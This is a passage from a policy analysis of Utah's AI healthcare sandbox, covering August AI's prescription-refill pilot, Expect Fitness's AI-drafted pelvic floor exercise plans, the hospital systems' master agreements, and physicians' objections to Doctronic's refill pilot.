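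The design does carry over to refills in one respect, because the simulated patients volunteered nothing and August had to ask the right questions to get the facts. Many refill patients, too, would not think to mention a new painkiller unless asked.

Bhatt and colleagues criticise existing tests for neglecting ambiguous and contradictory information, but they told their own simulated patients to be consistent throughout. The simulated patients were never confused, whereas real patients forget medicines and misremember doses. August also had no laboratory results or pharmacy records in the test, and refill decisions depend heavily on records.

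The cases also came from an existing set, so some of them may have been in the training data of the model behind August. Bhatt and colleagues raise this concern about ordinary vignette tests. Having a simulated patient reword the case probably reduces the problem, but the facts of the case stay the same.

Bhatt and colleagues themselves wrote that a health AI needs extensive real-world testing before clinical use. But they also treated the app's popularity as validation of its quality. August has 1.5 million users, so people evidently find it useful or convenient, but most of them have no way to check whether its answers are right.

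A more relevant test would give August realistic refill requests, include some with a hidden reason to refuse, and count how many of those requests it renewed. The test would take little work to run because the company already has the simulated patients. Doctronic's figures from May have gaps, but they came from actual refill requests.

### What August may refill, and for whom

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applies a common set of terms to August, Doctronic and Legion, while each company's agreement sets its formulary, benchmarks and the contents of its monthly reports. August's software has the usual limits of a refill pilot, and the patient's condition must be stable. The Office has excluded emergency and acute care from all the pilots, along with higher-risk patients who need continuous monitoring.

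The formularies for the three pilots cover common drugs for chronic conditions and for maintaining mental health, and none includes a controlled substance. The Office publishes each list in full in the signed agreement, so outside doctors and pharmacists can check August's list before the first patient uses the service. Outside reviewers checked Doctronic's list after launch and found that it included flecainide.

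August's software must escalate a case on much the same grounds as Doctronic's, and also if the patient's condition seems to be getting worse. It has the same kind of limit on refills before a patient must visit a clinician.

The Office says it writes the agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". This is plausible during prior review, because sending the hard cases to a physician leaves the AI with easier ones, which should raise the agreement rate on the refills it recommends.

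It is less plausible once prior review ends, because the company must then pay for a clinician's time on every escalation but not on an automatic refill. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore. At an assumed $150 an hour, $4 pays for about a minute and a half of a physician's time. The common terms set no price for August, but any company that sells cheap refills will want fewer escalations, and the Office should watch for an escalation rate that falls without a good explanation.

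### The physician and the pharmacist

As with Doctronic, each refill goes out under the name of a physician who works for the company, whether or not that physician has looked at the case.

August must also give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional on its staff. August will have the original prescriber's details from checking the prescription and can share them if a pharmacist asks. Access to the prescriber may be the more useful safeguard, since the prescriber knows why the patient takes the drug and August's staff may never have dealt with the patient.

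It is hard to guess how often pharmacists would send a refill back to August. A renewal of a drug the patient already takes, at the same dose, looks routine to a pharmacist, who may have no more information than August had.

Drug Topics (2026) raised a different concern about Doctronic, which requires patients to start the process online and photograph an old label. This may exclude people who are not comfortable with technology, and it does little for those who discover only at the pharmacy that they have no refills left. August's service also runs through an app, so at least the first problem probably applies to it too. Its existing users are, almost by definition, happy to use a health chatbot, so results from them may not hold for older or less confident patients.

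August must send the Office a monthly report on the tool's performance that contains no identifiable patient records. The agreement specifies the metrics. The Office says it verifies the key figures itself, starting with safety.

### When a refill can skip the physician

In the first phase, a physician reviews refills before they go to the pharmacist. From the second phase on, August's AI may send them to the pharmacist without that review. August can move to the second phase only after it meets the benchmarks in its agreement, and the Office says that missing a benchmark will keep it from advancing.

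The common terms do not specify the number of cases or the agreement rate required for that move. The 95% agreement rate in the Office's FAQ applies to care pathway pilots such as Nolla's, not to refills. For the last stage, the terms specify spot checks of 5% of refills in each class of medicine.

| | August AI | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | October 2026 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
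| Medicines | Common long-term medicines on the list in its agreement | 190 drugs for many conditions | A short list of psychiatric maintenance drugs |
| Patients | Stable on a medicine that a physician prescribed | Already have a prescription for the drug | Stable, with no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year |
| Prior review ends | When August meets the benchmarks in its agreement | After 250 prescriptions in a medication group, if the Office approves | After 250 requests with over 98% agreement |
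| Final checks | 5% of refills in each class | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly sample |
| Status in mid-October 2026 | Not started | Prior review | Not started |

Sampling within each class keeps common drugs from crowding out rarer ones, as Doctronic's group-by-group rule does under prior review. But 5% of a small class is very few cases. If August issued 40 refills in a class in a month, a clinician would look at two.

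A 5% sample is also slow to reveal a repeated mistake. If the software wrongly renewed the same drug for 10 patients, the chance that the sample would include at least one of those refills is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. It would take 14 such mistakes to make detection more likely than not, and 59 to bring the chance to 95%. With a 10% sample, the top of Doctronic's range, 10 mistakes would give a 65% chance. These figures assume that clinicians recognise every mistake they review. Complaints from patients and queries from pharmacists could reveal a problem sooner, but only if its effects are noticeable.

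A flat percentage also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake in each drug class could do. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner is much more dangerous than wrongly renewing an allergy pill. If August's formulary includes both, it would make sense to check the riskier class more often.

### When the pilot might start

ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the pilot had not begun by 8 October 2026. It had still not begun by 17 October, but a delay does not count against August AI's 12 months.

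August may be slow to start, as the earlier pilots were. Doctronic took about three months to go from signing to its first refills, and Legion had not opened about seven months after signing. At Doctronic's pace, August would begin around January 2027. Nine months after opening, Doctronic was still under prior review, in which physicians check every refill. If August's review lasts as long, it would continue until at least October 2027.

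August might grow faster if many of its users already live in Utah, because it could recruit patients from among them. Its published user numbers are worldwide totals, so it is hard to tell how many do. With faster growth, August would also sooner reach the point where most refills go out without a physician reviewing them.

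## Expect Fitness and pelvic floor exercise plans

August AI's software may only continue treatments that a doctor has already chosen. Expect Fitness, a New York company that streams workouts to pregnant women and new mothers, has permission for its platform to propose new ones. The platform will ask a woman about her symptoms and draft an exercise plan to treat them, which is normally a physical therapist's job. Because the pilot involves no medicines, it will also show how well Utah's staged review, developed mostly for prescriptions, works for another kind of care.

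### What pelvic floor therapy treats

The pelvic floor is a layer of muscle across the base of the pelvis that supports the bladder, womb and bowel and helps hold in urine and stool. Pregnancy strains these muscles for months, and a vaginal birth stretches and sometimes tears them. Many women then leak urine when they cough or run. University of Utah Health also treats women after delivery for difficulty emptying the bladder, pain during sex, and pressure or a bulge in the vagina. A bulge is often a prolapse, in which an organ such as the womb sinks because the muscles no longer hold it up. Surgery can correct a prolapse, but University of Utah Health tells patients to wait until they have finished having children and offers pelvic floor therapy to ease symptoms in the meantime.

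A therapist takes a history, often examines the muscles by hand, and then teaches exercises. In the best-known exercise, the patient tightens and lifts the pelvic floor, holds for a few seconds and lets go. Women who learn this from instructions alone quite often get it wrong, for example by bearing down. Other patients have pelvic floor muscles that are already too tense. They need to learn to relax those muscles first, and strengthening exercises can make their pain worse. Patients can report pain in an app, but the app can't check by touch whether a muscle is weak or tense, and the two problems need nearly opposite plans.

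### Getting treatment in Utah

University of Utah Health runs a clinic in Salt Lake City for pregnant women and new mothers with pelvic floor symptoms, and describes it as the only one in the Mountain West. Patients need a referral. The clinic aims to contact them within 7 to 10 business days and books appointments two to three weeks ahead, so they would typically wait three to five weeks. Waits at ordinary physical therapy practices may differ. Distance is probably the bigger obstacle for many women. St. George, in the southwest of the state, is about 300 miles from the clinic.

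However, women in Utah can already get this care remotely. Origin's *Virtual Physical Therapy in Utah* advertises an online clinic for pelvic floor problems, pregnancy and recovery after birth. Sword Health sells a remote programme called Bloom to employers and health plans. Its specialists all have doctorates in physical therapy. They design each woman's plan, usually with four sessions a week, and adjust it as she progresses.

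Compared with existing services, the pilot may let a woman get a plan without waiting for a therapist or paying for much of the therapist's time. That advantage will be small at first, because a clinician has to check every plan before the patient sees it. It could become large if most plans later go out unchecked, but that would also make the safety questions harder.

### The physical therapy licence

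The licensing law at issue is presumably the Utah Code's *Physical Therapy Practice Act*, which defines the practice of physical therapy broadly. The definition, as printed in a bill (Utah Legislature, 2025), includes instructing people in physical activities for "preventative and therapeutic purposes", reducing the risk of injury, and "promoting and maintaining health and fitness". The Utah Code also defines the tests that therapists use, which include measuring muscle strength, endurance and tone.

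Read literally, the words about health and fitness would cover every gym instructor in the state. Probably nobody enforces them that way, and Expect Fitness has been selling recorded workouts without a special agreement. The new product is much closer to therapy because the platform assesses each woman's symptoms and gives her exercises meant to treat them.

The Utah Code exempts some people, including physicians, from this licence requirement. A doctor could therefore give a patient the same plan without breaking the licensing law. Software can't use that exemption, so the agreement treats the platform as complying with the physical therapy rule.

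### The company's earlier products

Expect Fitness described its business in MIT Solve's *Expect Fitness, Inc* (2025), a health competition entry led by co-founder Dara Cook. The company's main selling point is that obstetricians and gynaecologists approve every workout, and it reported that 17 practising physicians do this. Its research partner, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had an exercise clinic for pregnant women but found that it mostly reached wealthy women with childcare and no job. The university wanted something that women with broken-up schedules could use at home. The company's earlier entry, also listed as *Expect Fitness, Inc* on MIT Solve, focused on gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy.

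The company has one earlier pelvic floor product, an audio-only training programme. A physical therapist designed it, a urogynaecologist (a surgeon who specialises in pelvic floor problems) approved it, and the company used AI to produce it. AI has a much smaller role in this programme than in the Utah pilot, because every listener hears exercises that two specialists have already judged suitable for general use.

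An individual plan also requires deciding which exercises suit a particular woman. If the Utah platform only picks from exercises that clinicians have vetted, each exercise should be reasonable in itself, and the mistakes will be poor matches, such as a strengthening programme for a woman whose muscles are too tense. If it can also write new exercises, the vetting doesn't help much. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants fixed, rules-based limits in any future pilot that starts new prescriptions, and the same requirement would make sense here.

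### Who can use it

The service is for adult women, not only those who have recently given birth. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that it will design plans for adult women, and the Office doesn't mention childbirth where it sets out what Expect Fitness may do. Stevens described the service more narrowly, as "postpartum physical therapy", an understandable mistake because the company's whole business is built around pregnancy and recovery from birth.

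Kaia Health, which offers a pelvic health programme through employers, notes that falling oestrogen in menopause can weaken muscles and make tissues less elastic, which raises the risk of leakage and prolapse. A new leak in a 60-year-old has different possible causes from one in a 30-year-old who gave birth two months ago. The agreement lets Expect Fitness treat both groups, although nearly all of its published experience is with patients like the younger woman.

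Nolla's acne pilot excludes anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and a similar exclusion for Expect Fitness would shut out many of its existing customers. The Utah Office of AI Policy's application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, requires a company to name the vulnerable groups that could use its product, and gives pregnant and breastfeeding patients as examples.

### From symptoms to a plan

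According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Expect Fitness's agreement allows it to assess patients, screen their symptoms, give them conservative physical therapy exercises (treatment without surgery or drugs), and provide tools for managing their care.

During the assessment, the software sorts each case into a category. The category also determines how much human attention a woman gets, because only the lowest-risk plans can move to spot checks.

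This is a sensible use of a therapist's time, but wrongly putting a woman in the lowest-risk group becomes more serious than other mistakes, because she gets both the wrong plan and the lightest review. The spot checks therefore need to cover whether the patient belonged in the group, as well as whether the exercises suited the group.

Each clinical agreement must also list the "hard stops" that force an escalation. The Office's FAQ gives examples for Nolla, such as severe acne, but none for Expect Fitness. A reasonable list for pelvic floor patients would include fever, heavy bleeding, a wound that has opened, a swollen calf (a possible sign of a blood clot), sudden inability to urinate, and numbness around the genitals (a possible sign of pressure on the nerves of the lower spine). It should also include any bleeding after menopause.

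Those are the easy cases, because a fixed rule can catch them if the patient answers truthfully. Other symptoms, such as trouble emptying the bladder or a bulge in the vagina, are harder to write a rule for because they are common reasons to seek pelvic floor therapy but may also need an examination. The platform will turn away many of the women it is meant to serve if it stops for all of these symptoms, but if it stops for none, some women will do exercises for weeks when they should have seen a doctor.

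University of Utah Health encourages women to have a medical provider check that they are healing well, and refers them for therapy if pain or discomfort persists. The pilot could also put the check first by asking new mothers whether they have had their postpartum check-up and withholding the exercise plan until they have. Most women have this check-up anyway, so the rule would add little burden.

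### Who checks the plans

The Office publishes review stages for care pathway pilots. It presents them as applying to both Nolla and Expect Fitness, but they refer to prescriptions, physicians and pharmacies. They also differ from the stages ASCO AI in Oncology reported for Nolla.

| | The Office's FAQ | ASCO AI in Oncology, on Nolla | Expect Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Two independent physicians approve every prescription | One physician approves every prescription, for up to 100 patients | A clinician checks every plan before the patient sees it |
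| Condition for moving on | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop over hundreds of cases | No threshold given | The Office's written approval |
| Second stage | Weekly retrospective review | Daily retrospective review, covering 500 patients | Full review continues for higher-risk patients |
| Last stage | Monthly sample of at least 10% | Weekly sample | Spot checks for the lowest-risk plans only |

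The patient and prescription figures for Nolla may be consistent, since a hundred patients could produce several hundred prescriptions if each comes back for refills. But the accounts do conflict on the number of physicians (one or two) and the frequency of reviews (daily or weekly). ASCO AI in Oncology drew partly on the company's press release, which might describe an older version of the plan. The signed agreement governs where the accounts conflict.

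The stages in the FAQ can't apply word for word to Expect Fitness, since no prescription goes to a pharmacy. Two physicians would also be an odd choice of reviewers, because few doctors write exercise programmes and a pelvic floor physical therapist would be more likely to notice a bad one. The 95% threshold and the 10% minimum would be reasonable for this pilot too, but it is less clear whether its contract includes them.

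How strict the condition about missed hard stops is depends on how many patients have a stop symptom. Suppose 300 women use the platform under full review and 5% of them, or 15, have one. Software that misses a tenth of such cases would still have about a 21% chance of catching all 15. As with Doctronic's refills, a reviewer can notice a miss only if the symptom is in the record.

Several other safeguards in the FAQ don't depend on prescribing, so they fit Expect Fitness better:

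- The company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure to the state within 24 hours. Clinicians then go back to checking everything.
- Patients can ask for a free telehealth visit with a licensed physician at any hour.
- The company must have malpractice cover for harm that starts with the AI, or insure itself, before it enrols anyone.

The Office also tests the product before signing. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants supply a working demo that staff can attack to find weaknesses and, if the product uses generative AI, the test cases from their own attempts to break it. TechBuzz News reported that the outside clinicians who comment on proposals can include physiotherapists. These reviewers are unpaid and have about a week to comment on 20 to 50 pages, which is enough time to spot a missing hard stop but probably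 not to check how the software behaves with difficult patients.

### The evidence for training at a distance

There is decent evidence that pelvic floor training helps some women when a therapist supervises it. MU Health Care, a university health system in Missouri, reports that, in its own research, women who had physical therapy once or twice a week after a caesarean had less pain and recovered faster than women who had none.

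The benefits of such exercise may depend heavily on supervision. *Exercise, Pelvic Floor Training May Improve Sexual Function in Endometriosis* (Atta, 2026) describes a recent Norwegian trial of 81 women with endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Researchers randomly assigned the women to a course on managing pain, or to the same course plus four months of exercise and pelvic floor training, with one supervised session a week and further training at home. At four months, the women who trained had higher sexual function scores than those who took only the course, but at 12 months the benefit had gone.

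Perhaps the women stopped exercising once the weekly sessions ended, or contact with an instructor had produced part of the effect. The first explanation would be good news for Expect Fitness, because an app can keep reminding a woman to train long after a clinic would have discharged her. The second would be bad news, because an app can't replace the instructor. The trial was also small and measured sexual function in women with one particular disease, so it provides little evidence about leakage after childbirth.

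Researchers in Sweden and the Netherlands have run randomised trials closer to what Expect Fitness plans, testing phone apps that coach women through pelvic floor training for urinary leakage. Women with the Swedish app improved more over three months than women waiting for treatment. In the Dutch trial, the app worked about as well over four months as ordinary care from a family doctor. These results make it plausible that many women can train without a therapist present. But health professionals designed both programmes in advance, so neither trial tested a plan written by AI. In its MIT Solve entry, Expect Fitness gave no trial results for its own audio programme.

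The Utah pilot could fill part of this gap, but only if it records whether women get better. For care pathway pilots, the Office describes routine reports on agreement with clinicians, hard stops, escalations and complaints. A platform could do well on all of these and still give women exercises that don't work. Expect Fitness's agreement may require more. If it doesn't, the company could give patients a standard symptom questionnaire at the start and again after three months, which would take each patient a few minutes. The results would also need a comparison group, because many women improve in the months after a birth without treatment.

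### A wrong exercise and a wrong drug

A wrong exercise plan is usually less dangerous than a wrong drug. A blood thinner can cause a serious bleed without warning, and a patient can't take back a swallowed dose. An unsuitable exercise tends to hurt or not help, and she can stop at once. Any damage also builds up over repeated sessions, which gives the platform several chances to ask how she is doing and change the plan. The Office's stated rule is to require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm and be harder to undo. By that standard, retrospective review is easier to justify for low-risk exercise plans than for most of the medicines on Doctronic's list.

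However, hard exercise too soon after a caesarean or a bad tear can disturb healing, and heavy straining can make a prolapse worse.

A wrong diagnosis is the more serious danger. A woman whose pelvic pressure comes from a tumour, or whose pain comes from an infection, may follow a harmless exercise plan for two months because an app with the state's permission gave it to her, while the cause goes untreated. A drug safety list would not catch this error. It is more likely among adult women in general than among new mothers, who usually have an obvious cause for their symptoms and have recently seen a doctor or midwife. Women whose symptoms have no clear link to a birth should therefore probably start in the group whose plans a therapist always reviews.

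## The agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health

August AI, Expect Fitness and Nolla offer their services directly to patients. The other two agreements Utah announced in October are with hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, which already have patients, doctors and medical records. Each is a master agreement for later pilots, none of which the Office had approved by 17 October 2026.

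### The two hospital systems

Intermountain Health is Utah's largest health system. It is a nonprofit with 34 hospitals and about 400 clinics in six western states, according to UHIN, a Utah network for exchanging health data. Its medical groups have about 4,600 physicians and advanced care providers, according to Foundation Health, one of its suppliers. Intermountain also owns Select Health, an insurer with more than a million members, so it both provides and pays for some patients' care.

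University of Utah Health, part of a state university, combines hospitals and clinics with schools of medicine, nursing, pharmacy and dentistry, so it also trains clinicians and does research. An alliance with CommonSpirit Health extends its expertise to patients at five CommonSpirit hospitals in Utah, according to the American Hospital Association's *CommonSpirit Health and University of Utah Health announce new strategic clinical partnership*. A pilot at the university would not automatically cover those five hospitals, because each sandbox agreement applies only to the organisation it names.

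### What they signed

The three tasks that Stevens listed for the new pilots, prescription renewals, acne care and postpartum physical therapy, all belong to the companies rather than the hospitals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assigns refills to Doctronic, Legion and August AI, acne to Nolla, and pelvic floor exercises to Expect Fitness. Its FAQ does not mention either hospital system. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also covers the companies' pilots separately from the hospitals' decision to sign on. The Utah News Dispatch report could suggest that the hospitals are running pilots too, because it said the Office had signed contracts with the two systems "and other companies" to test tools.

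Both hospital systems refill prescriptions and care for new mothers, of course, but their licensed clinicians make the decisions, so they need no exception.

A master agreement suits a hospital that may want to test several tools in different departments, but it is of little use to a start-up with one product.

The hospital pilots will probably use regulatory mitigation, since the Office's record lists each one at 12 months, the legal limit for a first test of that kind. A joint interpretation agreement would make sense only once a hospital had a particular tool and was unsure whether a rule allowed it. The phrase "to test tools and report back" therefore describes what the two systems may do later.

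Until the Office approves a pilot, neither system has an authorised tool, participating patients, a relaxed rule or a start date. Some of the conditions are predictable. The Office says every clinical pilot starts with direct human oversight, and the monthly reports and audits that the law requires of companies apply to hospitals too. The Office now wants outside evaluators to vet every new proposal. August AI and the other companies signed before that step existed, so a hospital's proposal could be among the first to go through it.

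Because the master agreements are open-ended, a hospital can keep proposing new pilots, while a company must leave the sandbox after at most three years of testing. This is reasonable if each pilot tests something new, but less so if a hospital could propose an updated version of the same software as a new pilot and get another three years. The Office can prevent this by refusing approval, and it should probably say in advance how different a tool must be to qualify for a new pilot.

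Utah's promise also applies only within the state. For example, Intermountain could not use a Utah pilot to let software renew prescriptions at its Colorado hospitals. It would have to run one process in Utah and another elsewhere, which may make small pilots less attractive to it than to a company that operates only where it has permission.

### The AI they already use

Both systems have used AI before, and most hospital AI needs no state exception. A hospital can let software suggest a refill as long as a licensed person makes the decision, but it needs an agreement with the state if it wants the refill to go out before that person reviews it.

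Intermountain has a good example of the first kind. Hospitals send details of certain cases to registries, databases for tracking treatment and results, and staff usually have to read each patient's chart to find those details. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI takes on clinical data at Intermountain Health* describes a plan to give this work to software from Layer Health, starting with the registries for stroke, weight-loss surgery and cardiovascular disease. Intermountain's own data team will check the software's accuracy before the hospital system uses it more widely.

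This resembles the state's staged review, but the software's output is much easier to check. A stroke patient's arrival time is normally in the chart, so the data team can tell whether the software found it. A refill decision often has no such answer to check against, so Doctronic's pilot has to rely on agreement between doctors. Registry mistakes are also less serious because they distort statistics, while a mistaken refill can injure someone.

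In a second Intermountain project, separate from the state agreement, Foundation Health is supplying AI to communicate with patients of the health system's specialty pharmacy. Specialty pharmacies handle expensive or complicated drugs. Reminding a patient that a delivery is due requires no clinical judgement, but a patient who replies that they have missed three doses may need a pharmacist. A clerical tool can therefore come close to clinical work without anyone planning it.

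University of Utah Health has published more about its AI principles than about particular tools. It lists five principles: patient safety and clinical effectiveness, ethics and equity, privacy and security, transparency and trust, and continuous improvement. It also commits to validating and monitoring AI and to using it to enhance human expertise without replacing it. These aims are sensible, but they include no accuracy standard and no committee that can refuse a tool.

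Two of the commitments could conflict with a sandbox pilot. The first is that AI should reliably *support* clinical decisions, but the main use of a state exception is to let software act before a clinician has decided. The second is that AI systems must be explainable to clinicians and patients. Read strictly, this would rule out most products built on large language models, because their developers can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. The university presumably reads it more loosely, but it would have to decide what counts as an explanation before letting a model renew prescriptions.

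Nina de Lacy, a psychiatrist at University of Utah Health's Huntsman Mental Health Institute, said in the health system's *Amplifying Impact* (2026), "We don't need AI to treat schizophrenia." She wants it to help care for the 20% of people with mild to moderate anxiety or depression and take over paperwork so that clinicians can see patients with more complex illnesses sooner. The institute also hopes to use AI to detect illness earlier.

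De Lacy's argument is a plausible reason for the university to join, though she made it in July, two months before the university signed, and was not explaining the agreement. An AI that treated mild depression would be doing work that requires a license, so the university would need either a clinician responsible for each decision or an exception from the state.

The university and the Office already had close ties. De Lacy and Zach Boyd, the Office's director, co-wrote a commentary on Utah's approach to regulating mental health AI, according to the Huntsman Mental Health Institute. The State of Utah also lists staff from both hospital systems among the Office's advisers on healthcare AI.

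Intermountain's reasons are harder to guess, but its two projects suggest an interest in saving staff time. A system with 400 clinics must handle many routine refills.

### What a hospital knows about the patient

A hospital's largest advantage over an app is probably its medical records. Software connected to them could look up the test results and doctors' notes that are missing from Doctronic's pharmacy data.

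Doctronic's own results suggest that this would help, because physicians initially held back 9% of recommended renewals to get information such as lab results. A hospital would often already have those results, and software that could read them might also escalate fewer cases unnecessarily.

The record is still incomplete. It covers only the care that one system provided, so a university patient's record may lack important information from a visit to an Intermountain emergency department. Data sharing reduces such gaps, and UHIN has announced that Intermountain will share more data to improve care for Utah patients. But no exchange will include ibuprofen bought at a supermarket, and ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys.

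Records also contain mistakes. Medication lists often include drugs that the patient stopped taking long ago, so software that relied on the list could do worse than a chatbot that asked the patient. The software in a hospital pilot should therefore still question the patient, and escalate when the answers conflict with the record.

### Who takes over when the software stops

When Doctronic's software escalates a case, it goes to a physician who has probably never met the patient. A hospital can send it to the doctor who prescribed the drug and knows why. The same goes for treatments that need an examination. A therapist at the university's pelvic floor clinic could examine a woman by hand, which an app can't do, and software could then adjust her exercises between visits. (Nothing suggests that the university has proposed such a pilot.)

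The doctor who knows the patient may also be busy. If a hospital's software escalated 28% of refill requests, as Doctronic's did, clinicians would receive 280 of every 1,000. That would save a lot of work once prior review ended, but until then they would also have to check the other 720. A company can hire physicians just for this task, but if a hospital adds it to its doctors' existing work, they may approve requests too quickly to check them carefully.

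The saving may also be smaller than it looks, because many health systems already let nurses or pharmacists renew routine prescriptions under a written protocol. The software would often replace them rather than a doctor, so a fair test would compare its decisions with those of nurses and pharmacists.

### Who checks the tool

August AI and Doctronic are testing products they need to sell. A hospital buying a tool can reject it, and is likely to be less forgiving of its mistakes. US hospitals also usually have a committee of doctors and pharmacists that decides which drugs to stock and how staff should use them. That committee could review a refill formulary before it went to the state, and might well have objected to flecainide, which Doctronic's reviewers missed.

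However, hospitals have their own reasons to want a tool to succeed, since they save on staff if it works and a university may have developed it. Internal review is therefore a useful addition to the state's review but a poor replacement for it. The draft law of November 2026 would make some of this internal review compulsory. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists six questions that the law would require hospitals to answer in writing about every AI tool.

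Intermountain has a stronger incentive than most sellers to avoid bad refills because it also runs an insurance business, Select Health. If a bad refill puts a Select Health member in hospital, Intermountain pays for much of the treatment. A company that charges $4 for a renewal loses very little unless the patient sues. Intermountain's incentive is weaker for patients with other insurers, because their hospital stays bring it revenue.

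### Following patients afterwards

A hospital has a good chance of finding out whether a refill harms a patient, because the patient may come back for a blood test or go to its emergency department. Intermountain could also check Select Health members' insurance claims from other hospitals. Doctronic has to rely mostly on complaints to learn of harm.

Intermountain could introduce a refill tool at some clinics first and compare their patients' admissions and laboratory results with those of patients at clinics still waiting for it. This could provide evidence about patient outcomes that agreement rates can't. The comparison would be fairly convincing if Intermountain chose the first clinics at random. The Office would need to ask for it when approving the pilot, because a comparison group is much harder to reconstruct later.

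A large system could also collect cases quickly. If 200 of Intermountain's clinicians took part and each had two suitable requests per working day, the software would handle 400 refills a day, or 6,000 in three weeks. That would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a serious harm that occurs once in 2,000 refills.

But the same speed would put patients at risk. Without prior review, software with that error rate would seriously harm somebody about once a week. A wrong setting at a hospital could affect hundreds of patients before anyone noticed, while a start-up handling 20 refills a day would do less damage in the same time. The Office says every agreement must state how many people can use the product. That limit may matter more for a hospital pilot than for a small company's.

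### Which patients it would reach

Unlike people who open a refill app, patients who message their usual clinic have not chosen to use AI, and they may assume that their doctor will read the message. Utah requires a disclosure that would correct this assumption, but patients may feel unable to object to something their own hospital has arranged. A hospital pilot should make the clinic's usual process as easy to choose as the AI, including for patients who would then wait longer for a refill.

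Hospital pilots would also do less for people with no regular doctor, whose needs are the strongest argument for selling refills directly to patients. A hospital is least likely to have a recent test for these people or a doctor who knows them, so good results among its established patients would be little evidence of how safely the same software would treat these people through an app.

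## Doctors' objections and the outside evaluators

Doctors' organisations have mostly criticised Utah's prescribing pilots, and nearly all of the criticism concerns Doctronic, the only refill company with patients. The criticism was mild when Doctronic's pilot launched in January 2026. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Politico that AI had "limitless opportunity" to improve medicine but posed serious risks without physicians' input, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. The strongest objection came in April from Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Division of Professional Licensing.

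### The Board asks for a suspension

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the Office to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, "pending further discussion". Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it; one physician and the two representatives of the public did not. Three of the signers are physician assistants, although Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) called all 11 doctors.

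The Board complained that nobody had consulted it. It learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and it wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal beforehand. It also argued that each refill is a clinical decision, because somebody has to consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that review, it said, a patient may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. It also alleged that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety.

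The state refused a day later. Boyd and the Division's director, Mark Steinagel, replied in a letter from the Utah Department of Commerce that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They invited the Board to study the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could review them. They added in a footnote that, under Utah's open meetings law, a public body may make such recommendations only in a public meeting.

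The Board fixed that problem on 21 May, when it voted unanimously to ratify the letter after a briefing on the law, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Both public members attended and told their colleagues why they had not signed, though the minutes omit their reasons. The vote made the request for a suspension the Board's formal position. The Office is not required to act on the request and has not done so.

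Two national organisations also wrote letters. On 13 May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported a suspension. On 25 June, the American College of Physicians made a narrower request, urging the Board to oppose any move to autonomous refills until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe, effective and equitable. The state could grant this without closing the pilot, because Doctronic could continue under prior review.

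### The doctors' reasons and the replies

Prior review is a good answer to the concern about supervision for the patients Doctronic has served so far, but the American College of Physicians objects mostly to the later phases. The state replies that Doctronic has to prove itself at each phase and that the Office can change or cancel the pilot. Some outside commentary has been more favorable. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in the health policy journal *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the pilot's safeguards as meaningful.

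The second worry is that the software will miss a change in the patient's condition. Alan Smith, the Board's chair, said in May that an AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it gets, and that patients leave things out, sometimes on purpose. Doctronic's reviewers had held back some renewals for more information, and the American College of Physicians took this as a sign that physicians are still needed. The state cited the software's questions and escalation rules in reply. The Office later proposed firmer rules on health records.

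The Board compares the software with a refill as a doctor should handle it, while Doctronic compares it with ordinary practice, in which it says doctors often renew a prescription without speaking to the patient. Both descriptions can be true. A chatbot that asks about eight topics may well catch more than a busy practice that approves lisinopril in ten seconds, but it will probably catch less than a practice whose nurse remembers that the patient skipped a kidney test. The comparison depends on how often an ordinary refill catches a problem, and neither the Board's letter nor the state's reply gives a figure.

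Doctors also fear that patients will lose contact with them. The American College of Physicians pointed out that a doctor handling a refill request may notice that an illness is getting worse and call the patient in. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association told the Board on 18 June that her organisation does not believe AI should replace care. She suggested setting guidelines for what AI can do now and then extending its use slowly.

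Part of the Office's answer is that the system should lighten clinicians' workload, make refills more continuous and reach more patients, according to *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (Cabrera, 2026). Matt Pavelle of Doctronic likewise said at the launch that the partnership would help patients, pharmacists and physicians work together more efficiently. The pilots also limit how many refills a patient can get before having to see a clinician.

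That limit guarantees contact with a clinician, but not necessarily with the patient's own doctor. A telehealth visit with one of the company's doctors would apparently count. The objection is therefore strongest for patients who already have a good doctor and could lose that relationship. For people without one, a compulsory visit may be more contact than they had before.

It is unclear who is responsible when a refill injures somebody. William Hamilton, a physician on the Board, reminded his colleagues in June that liability matters. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract is vague about Doctronic's accountability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now forbids companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. That rule and compulsory insurance improve a patient's chance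 of compensation, but they don't settle how a court would divide the blame between the company and a physician whose name is on a refill they never saw.

The allegation about money is the weakest part of the Board's letter, which offers no evidence for it. Boyd and Steinagel denied that the state had any interest in a company's finances. But Doctronic obviously has a financial interest, and the Office has a milder interest of a different kind, because "Foster Innovation" is one of its three stated objectives. These interests don't prove bad faith, but they are good reasons to have someone else check the results.

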